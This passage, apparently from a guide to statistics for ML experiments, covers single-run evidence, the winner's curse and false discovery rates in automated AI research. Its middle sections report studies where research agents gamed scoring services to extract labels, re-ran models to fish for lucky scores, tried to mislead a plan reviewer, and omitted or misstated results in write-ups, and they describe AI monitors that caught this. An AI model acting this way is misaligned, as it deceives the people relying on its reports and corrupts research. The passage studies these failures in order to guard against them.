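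The Bayesian calculation also stays the same whether the researcher planned to stop at six pairs or stopped because the result looked good, but the problem of false positives remains. With a prior that treats all effects as equally plausible, stopping once the probability of an improvement exceeds 97.5% gives the same errors as waiting for *p* < 0.05. With a more sceptical prior, the conclusion depends on whether readers accept that prior. A developer deciding for itself can use its own prior, but researchers who have to persuade other teams are usually better off with a sequential design that controls the error rate.

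A researcher who has looked at the results without such a plan can treat the first six pairs as a pilot and test the hypothesis only on new pairs.

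## When a run is too expensive to repeat

A researcher can often afford six pairs of fine-tuning runs on a small model, but rarely six pairs of large pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues cite another team's ten repeated runs of a model with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a single run of 16,000 GPU-hours for each variation of its final recipe.

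### Effects far above the noise

If runs typically differ by 2 points and a method gains 30, a second run adds little evidence. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, computing a model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of the final recipe gave a margin of ±0.02, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

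This argument depends on a measured noise level, but a single run provides only the test's own error bar. For the Greek reasoning models, that was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that variation between training runs was about twice as large.

The argument also holds only if extreme runs are rare. The web agent's success rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 when only the seed changed, so even an 80-percentage-point gain could have been luck.

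A large effect can also be real but depend on the rest of the training recipe. The higher precision made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped a larger model with a different design.

### Decisions about one finished model

A company choosing between two finished models needs only a larger test, as explained earlier. But that test doesn't show which method to use for the next version, because the method that produced the better model may sometimes produce a bad one.

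### Ten wins out of ten

Single runs are easiest to justify when the comparison is repeated across settings. Suppose a researcher trains one model with method A and one with method B in each of ten settings, each with its own base model, training data and test prompts. Method B wins all ten. If the methods were equally good, each setting would be a coin toss, and the chance of the same method winning all ten would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002.

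This two-sided sign test needs no estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation. The result also shows that the benefit doesn't depend on one base model or dataset, which ten pairs of runs in one setting couldn't show. With a fixed budget, running one pair in each of ten settings is usually better than running ten pairs in one setting.

But the p-value is correct only if the ten results are independent. Settings that share a base model, a seed or a baseline run also share some random variation. The table shows how much this matters if the random differences are normally distributed and every pair of settings has the same correlation.

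| Correlation between the chance differences | Chance of ten wins for the same method when neither is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 100% |

When a researcher compares ten new models with a single baseline run, any two of the comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Even if the new method has no effect, there is a 1/11 chance that the baseline is the worst of the eleven runs and all ten models beat it, and the same chance that all ten lose to it. Testing one pair of models on ten benchmarks can be worse, because every benchmark measures the same two runs.

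Anthropic's study of automated alignment research covered ten kinds of failure but used only five original models. If the original model alone determined which method won, ten wins would count as only five independent wins, and the p-value would be 0.06.

Comparing runs that share a seed can also mislead. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* found that errors fell steadily across four training-set sizes when all four shared one seed, but the trend disappeared with new seeds. Four unrelated scores would appear in that order by chance one time in 24.

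Using the same judge in all ten settings can also bias every comparison in the same direction. If the judge scores a cautious tone as honesty and method B makes models sound cautious, B can win in all ten settings without making any model more honest. Adding more settings with the same judge would repeat the error. The researcher needs a second judge with different weaknesses, or human labels for a sample of answers.

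Selection weakens the result further. A useless method has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten settings, but if a researcher tries 100 useless methods, the chance that at least one wins all ten is about 9%. (The next section covers this problem.) Leaving out settings where the method lost has a similar effect. With two losses included, ten wins give a p-value of 0.04, and with five losses included, 0.30. The ten settings therefore need to be new and chosen before the researcher sees any results from them.

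Even ten independent wins don't show how large the benefit is in any one setting, and ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Borrowing the noise from a smaller model

Researchers who can't repeat a large run often repeat a small one and assume the noise is similar. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, did this for a new language model design that separates the computation for storing context from that for predicting the next word. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, with one seed each. They repeated the comparison with three seeds only at the second-smallest size, 131 million weights, using half the usual training data.

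The new design had a lower loss than a standard model at every size, by 0.042 at the smallest and 0.068 at the largest. It also beat a rival design that used the same extra computation by about 0.02. The test statistics for the repeated runs imply a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 0.003. Two other studies of small models found similar figures. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured 0.0027 across five seeds, and *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) estimated 0.0036.

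If that noise level carries over to the largest size, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.004. The lead of 0.068 over the standard design is about 17 times that, and the lead over the rival is about five times. Luck could reasonably explain the lead over the standard design only if the noise were about nine times higher in the large model, but an increase of less than three times would be enough to explain the lead over the rival. We can therefore be much more confident that the new design beats the standard one than about why it does.

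The repeated runs with different seeds measured only loss, so they give no noise estimate for the new design's gain of 2.3 to 3.1 points in average accuracy on five tests. A borrowed standard deviation has to be for the same score as the claimed improvement.

Evidence is mixed on whether noise estimates from small models carry over to large ones. In reinforcement learning for code, Zheng and colleagues found less variation at 32 billion weights than at 7 billion. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found no such decline in image generators, where the standard deviation between seeds stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average score at every size and stage of training.

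More training data doesn't reliably reduce the noise either. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data for their speech models from 100 to 460 hours, the standard deviation rose by a factor of 1.37. At 960 hours, the seed mattered much less for most of their measures.

Failed runs are the greatest danger, because they may not occur at all in small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Training was mostly stable, but two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size. If outliers were equally likely at every size, the chance of both being at the largest would be about 4%. This suggests that failures are more likely in larger models, but two are too few to establish a trend.

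*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) provides stronger evidence, with 20 seeds per setting. When the training data contained random noise, larger models diverged more often, meaning their loss rose sharply and stayed high. No run diverged on clean data at any model size.

A researcher can use the standard deviation measured on a smaller model if the claimed effect would still hold if the noise were several times higher. The smaller model's failure rate does not reliably predict the larger model's.

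### Whether the better method stays better

Comparing methods on small models may also favor the wrong one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for pretraining data by training models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, up to a billion weights. For each pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large model, averaged over three seeds.

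Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the right dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs, against 50% for guessing. Some of the errors came from noise, because the standard deviation between runs at a billion weights reached 2 points on most tasks for some datasets. Others probably occurred because the better dataset changed as models grew, since the datasets' performance curves often crossed.

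The success rate also depended heavily on the test. Small models predicted the results of an easy science test well, but were barely better than guessing on yes/no questions. On two coding tests, their success rate rose from near-guessing to about 80% when Magnusson and colleagues scored the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Alignment researchers could try the same with the probability of a refusal, although the study did not include safety scores.

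Rankings can change with the amount of training too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, small batches looked better early on, but larger batches overtook them. By contrast, the ordering of three ways to filter training tests in Zheng and colleagues' experiments was the same at both model sizes and with every seed. A small-scale win is a good reason to try a method on a large model, but it can't replace the large run. (A later section describes a method found by AI agents that did not carry over to a production model.)

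### Repeating only the last stage

Post-training costs much less than pretraining, so a researcher can repeat it several times from one saved base model. These repeats measure only the noise from post-training, so relying on them means assuming that earlier stages add little. That assumption was wrong in the jailbreak study, where repeating only post-training would have given an estimated standard deviation of about 2.1 points instead of 3.4.

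Repeating the last stage is enough for a claim about one base model. For a broader claim, the nested designs described earlier make better use of the same number of runs.

### Repeating only the baseline

Alternatively, the researcher can run the baseline several times and the new method once. This works well when many new methods are compared against the same baseline, as in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The researcher has to assume that the new method's scores vary as much as the baseline's.

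The single new run must then differ from the baseline's average by more than *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* baseline runs and *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution. The last column uses an *s* of 4 points, as in the sycophancy example.

| Baseline runs | Difference needed, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 19.9 points |
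| 5 | 3.0 | 12.2 points |
| 10 | 2.4 | 9.5 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 7.8 points |

Going from three baseline runs to five helps a lot, but no number of baseline runs can remove the luck in the single run of the new method. Baseline runs also can't reveal failures that only the new method has, such as a collapse in one run out of five.

### Sharing runs between comparisons

A researcher testing several changes can use every run to measure the effect of each change. Sengupta tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Each change was on in eight combinations and off in the other eight, so every comparison used all 16 runs. Testing one change at a time with the same precision would take 48 runs, eight for the baseline and eight for each change.

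This design assumes that complicated interactions between the changes are small. It can also show whether a change still helps when combined with others. One change lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but had almost no average effect across the combinations.

The first set of 16 runs contained no repeats, so Sengupta estimated the noise by assuming most effects were zero. Many were not, so the estimate was about six times too high. A second run of each combination corrected the estimate and revealed a benefit that Sengupta had first treated as noise.

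### Comparing checkpoints from one run

There is some evidence for using the variation between one run's checkpoints, which take almost no extra compute, as a stand-in for the variation between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, each with a billion weights. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between a run's last few checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an *R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

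These correlations show which benchmarks are noisier, but not how noisy they are. If the variation between runs were three times the variation between checkpoints on every benchmark, the correlation would still be perfect. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and most of their training, so if the run was unlucky, all of them will score badly.

Heineman and colleagues' measure still helps researchers choose a less noisy test. They also predicted large-scale results better from their small-scale experiments when they averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints.

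Stopping repeated runs early is also an unreliable way to save compute. In *The FID Lottery*, the ranking of seeds after a tenth of training correlated with the final ranking at only 0.39 to 0.61. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of 143,000 training steps to predict which runs would end badly.

### Wording a claim that rests on one run

A claim based on one run should describe the models that were trained, in the past tense, and give the number of runs. "Method B reduces sycophancy" is a prediction about future models. The table shows what a researcher could write instead.

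| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One run per method, noise unknown | "The model we trained with method B was sycophantic on 24% of prompts, against 30% for the model we trained with method A. We did not repeat either run." |
| One run per method, noise borrowed from a smaller model | The same, followed by: "Repeated runs of a smaller model had a standard deviation of 4 points. If that holds here, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 29% of the time." |
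| One run per method in each of ten new, independent settings | "Method B did better in all ten settings. We did not measure the variation between runs within any setting." |
| Two finished models and a large test | "Model B is less sycophantic than model A on these kinds of prompts." |

One run can't support words such as "stable" and "reliably", because they describe variation between runs. It also can't support "no loss of capability". Verma claimed from a single seed that training with 4-bit weights was as good as with 16-bit weights, then retracted the claim after calculating how many seeds the claim required.

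## How trying many ideas produces false discoveries

The comparisons so far involved one new method. A research agent is an AI system that proposes methods, trains models with them and reads the scores. It can test hundreds of methods within days. Even if every test is fair, the best result can be mostly luck, because picking the highest score favours lucky runs as well as good methods.

### The best of 150 equal methods

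Suppose an agent tries 150 methods for reducing sycophancy and trains one model with each. All 150 work equally well, but random variation in training and testing gives the scores a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 150 will be on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning method will look about 8 points better than it is.

This is the same winner's curse that affects elicitation, but with more attempts. Stopping the search at 50 methods would barely help, because the best of 50 would still look 6.7 points better than it is.

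Real methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average method is usually genuine. The share due to luck is

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the methods' true effects).

The table applies this to 150 methods with 3 points of noise.

| Standard deviation of the methods' true effects | Winner's apparent lead over the average method | Genuine part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
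| 0 points | 7.9 points | 0 points | 7.9 points |
| 1.5 points | 8.9 points | 1.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 3 points | 11.2 points | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 6 points | 17.8 points | 14.2 points | 3.6 points |

When an agent tries small variations of one recipe, the ranking of their scores will mostly reflect luck. The agent is more likely to pick a good idea if its ideas differ a lot, although the chosen idea's score will still be too high.

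### Fifty good ideas in a thousand

The winner's curse tends to make accepted improvements look larger than they are. Many of them can also be entirely false, even when each test has a false-positive rate of only 5%.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas. Fifty of them improve the score by one standard deviation, or 3 points, and the other 950 do nothing. The agent trains one model per idea and compares its score with the baseline's average, which it knows almost exactly from many runs. It accepts an idea that beats this average by more than 1.64 standard deviations, or 4.9 points. A useless idea passes this one-sided threshold 5% of the time.

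About 47 of the 950 useless ideas pass. A good idea truly improves the score by 3 points but needs another 1.9 points from chance to pass. This happens 26% of the time, so about 13 of the 50 good ideas pass. Of the roughly 60 accepted improvements, nearly four in five are false.

That share is the false discovery rate. It differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of useless ideas that pass. If a fraction *g* of the ideas are good, the false discovery rate is approximately

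5% × (1 − *g*) / (5% × (1 − *g*) + power × *g*).

| Good ideas per 1,000 | Power | Real improvements accepted | False improvements accepted | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 | 49 | 95% |
| 50 | 26% | 13 | 47 | 79% |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 47 | 54% |
| 200 | 26% | 52 | 40 | 44% |

Raising the power to 80% would take about six runs per idea, and more than half of the accepted improvements would still be false. Extra runs detect more of the good ideas, but 5% of the useless ones pass the threshold however many runs each idea gets. The false share depends heavily on how many of the ideas tried are good, which researchers usually don't know.

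Scores barely help to tell real improvements from false ones. With one run per idea, the accepted ideas that are real improvements show an average measured gain of 6.7 points, and the false ones show 6.2. Across all accepted ideas, the average measured gain over the baseline is 6.3 points, but the average true gain is 0.6. The highest scorer of the 1,000 ideas is a real improvement only about half the time.

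### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

Anthropic tried this kind of search in 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. It stands in for a future in which humans supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a model with half a billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chat answers was better, and the student had to learn from those imperfect labels.

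They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. They recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

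Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The best of 1,000 equally good methods would score only about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, so luck would produce a lead of 0.74 only if scores had a standard deviation of about 0.23. One of the top methods, which recovered 0.93, also combines the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds, so no single lucky seed could account for its score.

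But the agents' search also used the test data. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

As in elicitation, picking the best of several runs inflates the reported score. When the selection is repeated in every generation, luck can raise the score each time, and later models may inherit any real advantage of the chosen one. The final model may be good, but another team that follows the written method without the selection shouldn't expect the same result. Choosing a model by its score also breaks the terms of the problem, because the score depends on the correct labels, which contain information that the weak teacher never provided.

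Some agents extracted labels directly. They found the five test examples they were least sure about, submitted both possible answers for each, and kept whichever scored higher. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of checking solutions to maths problems and to coding problems. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

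They also tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and trains on corrected labels. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task. In production, its best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise floor, meaning that repeated runs of an unchanged method can differ by that much.

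That result doesn't show that the original gain was luck. The production model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect they measured those preferences poorly. A method can be truly better on the dataset where agents found it but useless on others, and no number of repeated runs on the original dataset would reveal the problem.

### 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures

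Chen and colleagues, whose capability check appeared earlier, ran a larger search and tested the winners more thoroughly. For each of ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy and deception, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. A method got an overall score of zero unless it improved every benchmark score.

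The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' result is probably too high, because it is the top score among about 150 noisy ones.

The bias could be large. The researchers tested only about four human ideas per failure, training each with three seeds. If they averaged the three scores and every method was equally good, the best agent method would still lead by about two standard deviations of a single run's score. The human researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the study doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

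The claim that the agents' methods reduce alignment failures has much better support. For each of the ten failures, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on it every time. The researchers had not used these scores to pick the top method, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate them.

A model from a lucky training run could still do well on both the original and hidden benchmarks. The tests on larger models help to rule this out, because they required new training runs from different base models. For these tests, the researchers used whichever leading method had done best on the hidden benchmark, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The chosen methods also did better than no training in almost every condition of Petri, which nobody had used to select them. Petri is an automated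 audit in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

It is much less clear that the winning methods were better than the ones they beat. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. Lower scores indicate greater safety.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
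|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The middle method captured nearly all of the benefit in both cases. On deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle method, although their combined error bars allow for anything from 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, because luck matters most when a search ranks methods of similar quality. The pattern could also arise if genuine gains on the benchmarks stop improving the audit score beyond some point. The researchers say that testing four methods for each of two failures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

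Filtering on a noisy measurement can add a similar bias. In a separate week-long search on a 72-billion-weight model, the researchers rejected any submission that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original model did. Many of the highest-scoring submissions failed this check. The winner's interval on the refusal scale started at 1.004, just below the limit of 1.005. When a search favours models close to a limit, some pass only because of measurement error, so the winner probably refuses somewhat more than measured.

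The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any of this noise. When one team of agents could see scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. The researchers retrained the method before this test and it still did very well on the original benchmark, so the gain there was real, but the belief that it applied to prompt injection in general was false.

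A claim about how to organise research agents needs repeated searches, just as a claim about a training method needs repeated training runs. Chen and colleagues found that the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when agents couldn't see each other's results. But they ran only one search per condition in this comparison, and repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than this 6.2-point drop, so they call the result suggestive.

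### Re-running a model in the hope of a better score

After the main searches, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to check the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had re-run the same model, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the benchmarks' format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans.

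Only the lucky re-runs worked. One re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became the study's reported winner. So the deliberate re-running that the monitors detected had little effect on the main results.

An honest search can inflate the best score nearly as much as deliberately exploiting noise. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. If two methods differ only in details that don't affect the result, trying both is statistically the same as running one of them twice. Removing every agent that intends to exploit noise would therefore leave most of the winner's curse in place.

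### Whether agents overclaim

The damage from a lucky score also depends on how agents describe it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two agents try to invent a new post-training technique. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to beat. The researchers compared the results with a human technique that neither model had seen.

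The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for its slower training. The one running Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that didn't help. Both agents reported inflated results, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some measures, while Sol left them out of its own.

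The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods, which made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much the agents were cheating, confused or inconsistent, but a reader who relied on the write-ups would have been misled in any case.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. But when the researchers read the agents' logs and code, they found no experiments hidden or misrepresented to make the results look better. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish, then reported negative results instead when the evidence didn't support them. Seven of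 the eleven collaborators who made a prediction in advance had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

The difference between the models doesn't fully explain the conflict, because both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with it, the agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One plausible explanation is that the agents had different goals. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a score, which a lucky run can do, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a convincing paper, and AI reviewers kept criticising claims that went beyond the evidence. Neither study tested this explanation, and together they cover only a few agent runs.

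A third study, *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the set-up matters. Agents tried to improve published models for scientific tasks such as forecasting forest carbon. In a pilot, the agents worked directly with the original code and data and gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported results on only a favourable part of the test set. The researchers then moved the test data out of the agents' reach, gave the scoring to a separate agent and had a third agent look for misconduct. The same kind of auditor had caught every known case from the pilot, but this one flagged none of the later runs.

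Even the more honest agents made mistakes that a reader would need to catch. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper working for the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers and caught all five.

The final papers also overstated what their negative results showed. One agent tried several ways of detecting when a model's data had changed. All of them failed in small experiments, and the agent then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". An agent that drops ideas after one weak test makes few false claims of progress, but in the example of 1,000 ideas, it would reject 37 of the 50 that help.

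### Failed attempts that nobody records

Human researchers also typically publish their final success and leave out the promising ideas that failed, as Wen and colleagues point out. If twenty teams each test a different useless idea at the 5% threshold, on average one will get a significant improvement by chance. If only that team publishes, readers will see its result but not the other nineteen.

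A single human team usually tries fewer ideas than a group of agents can, so its winner's curse should be smaller. But people across a field may try as many ideas as the agents do, and nobody can correct for the failures without knowing how many there were. Chen and colleagues could warn readers about the best of 150 methods because they knew how many had been tried.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used a chain of six AI agents to attempt four research papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the fourth. If they had reported only the accepted paper and not the number of attempts, their system would have appeared to succeed every time.

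Results that humans have already accepted can look too good as well. In one popular contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. The leaderboard accepted a carefully tuned baseline at 3,250 steps. Prime Intellect, an AI company, applied its own verification standard before giving the task to agents, and found that the same baseline needed 3,290. Its standard may have been stricter, but an agent that needed 3,270 steps would improve on Prime Intellect's figure and not on the leaderboard's.

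Research agents can record every attempt automatically, so their failures are in principle easier to count than those of human researchers, but outsiders often can't see the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Write-ups can't replace these records. Epoch AI's researchers learned why the agents had repeated their training runs by reading the transcripts, and a human who repeated runs for the same reason might have left no record of it.

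## Guarding automated research against false discoveries

Research agents can train hundreds of models before a person examines any of them, so researchers have to build safeguards into the pipeline before the search starts. A good pipeline measures the noise floor, logs every attempt, and freezes each method's description before anyone sees its score. It then screens the ideas using little compute, retests the promising ones with new seeds, and tests the best one once on data the agents have never used.

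### Before the first score

Researchers measure the noise floor by retraining the unchanged baseline with several seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) includes this step in a system where a language-model agent edits training scripts for spacecraft controllers. The agent searches freely using single noisy runs, but a result counts only after it passes a separate audit. The audit retrains the best configuration with new seeds and checks that its gain exceeds the measured noise by a fixed margin. It also undoes the agent's edits one at a time to find out which matter.

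The system was tested on two simulated problems: bringing two spacecraft together, and docking without entering a forbidden zone. In both, the audited controller beat the baseline by many times the measured noise. A random search over the same settings did not, and on the docking problem it found no controller that met the safety limit. Gains this large would pass almost any check, so the tests show that the audit accepts real improvements, but they don't show how many false ones it would stop.

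The system also logs every proposal, including invalid ones and those whose runs failed, so researchers know how many attempts to correct for. Before each run, the agent must write down its hypothesis and a numerical result that would count as failure, so it can't invent either one afterwards.

The frozen plan has to cover the analysis as well as the method. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run about 5,000 analyses on three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, while others encouraged the agent to look hard for support. The share of agents that reported support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. The prompt still shifted the results among analyses that an AI auditor had judged sound, so checking each analysis for errors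 isn't enough.

### Screening 1,000 ideas and confirming the survivors

In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 50 improve the score by one standard deviation (3 points) and 950 do nothing. Accepting ideas after one run each produced about 13 real improvements and 47 false ones. A two-stage design finds as many real improvements and removes nearly all the false ones.

In the first stage, the agent trains one model per idea and keeps the ideas whose models beat the baseline's average by more than 1.28 standard deviations, or 3.8 points. A useless idea passes 10% of the time and a good one 39%. About 115 ideas remain, of which 95 are useless and 20 are good.

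In the second stage, the agent trains eight new models for each idea that survived the first, and accepts the idea if their average beats the baseline at a one-sided 1% threshold. An average of eight runs has a standard error of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations, so the threshold is 2.33 × 0.35 ≈ 0.82 standard deviations, or 2.5 points. About one useless idea passes. Each good idea has a 69% chance of passing this stage, so about 13 good ideas pass. The whole search takes 1,000 + 115 × 8 ≈ 1,900 runs.

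Spreading the same budget evenly would work much worse. With two runs for every idea, the agent would need a threshold of 0.1% to accept only one useless idea, and only two of the 50 good ideas would pass. Finding 13 good ideas would take about six runs per idea, or 6,000 runs.

The screening run should not count towards the confirmation because of the winner's curse. Averaging it with the eight new runs would roughly triple the number of false improvements. Some of the curse remains even with new runs alone. The good ideas that are accepted show an average gain of 3.5 points instead of 3, because those with unlucky confirmation runs are rejected.

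These figures hold only if the researcher knows the noise, has measured the baseline precisely, and trains runs whose chance errors are independent. If the true standard deviation is 4.5 points instead of 3, the same thresholds let through about 11 useless ideas. If the baseline's average comes from only eight runs and happens to be one standard error too low, about 16 useless ideas pass, because every comparison shares the error. Errors are not independent if, for example, agents build many ideas on one lucky saved model, and all of those ideas can then pass together.

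### Correcting for many comparisons

With a fixed 1% threshold, the number of false improvements grows with the number of useless ideas that reach the second stage. Standard corrections adjust the threshold for the number of tests. Suppose an agent tests six ideas and gets the p-values below. Five are under 5%, but if none of the ideas worked and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall under 5% about 26% of the time.

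| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Ideas accepted | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the p-value threshold for every test. This keeps the chance of accepting even one useless idea below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but accepts more ideas. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large, which here is 0.027.

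The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. The limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is *k* × 5%/6. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit, here 0.031, and accepts that idea and every idea with a smaller p-value, including the one at 0.027, even though 0.027 exceeds its own limit. The method is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation, whereas the guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm hold under any correlation.

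For the 115 survivors in the two-stage design, Bonferroni would leave about 6 real improvements and almost no false ones, while Benjamini-Hochberg would leave about 12 real ones and, on average, half a false one. Either method needs to correct for only 115 tests, not 1,000, because the confirmation p-values use none of the screening runs. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for a pipeline that will test its winners again.

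### Ideas that arrive one after another

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg need all the p-values at once, but an agent usually has to decide about one idea before it proposes the next. Alpha-investing, developed by Foster and Stine, starts with an amount of permitted error, subtracts some for every test, and adds some back for every discovery.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a system around a successor called LORD. Its limit for idea *t* is

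γₜ × *W* + (α − *W*) × (the sum of γₜ₋ⱼ over every earlier discovery *j*),

where α is the target false discovery rate, *W* is the starting budget, and the γ values are shrinking weights that add up to 1.

With a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%, the first idea needs a p-value below 0.00027. If it succeeds, the limit for the second idea rises to 0.0025. If nothing succeeds, the limit for the hundredth idea is about 0.000002. Detecting a gain of one standard deviation with 80% power would take about 19 runs for the first idea and 30 for the hundredth, so a good idea that arrives after a long series of failures is easier to miss. (A later version, LORD++, pays larger rewards after the first discovery.)

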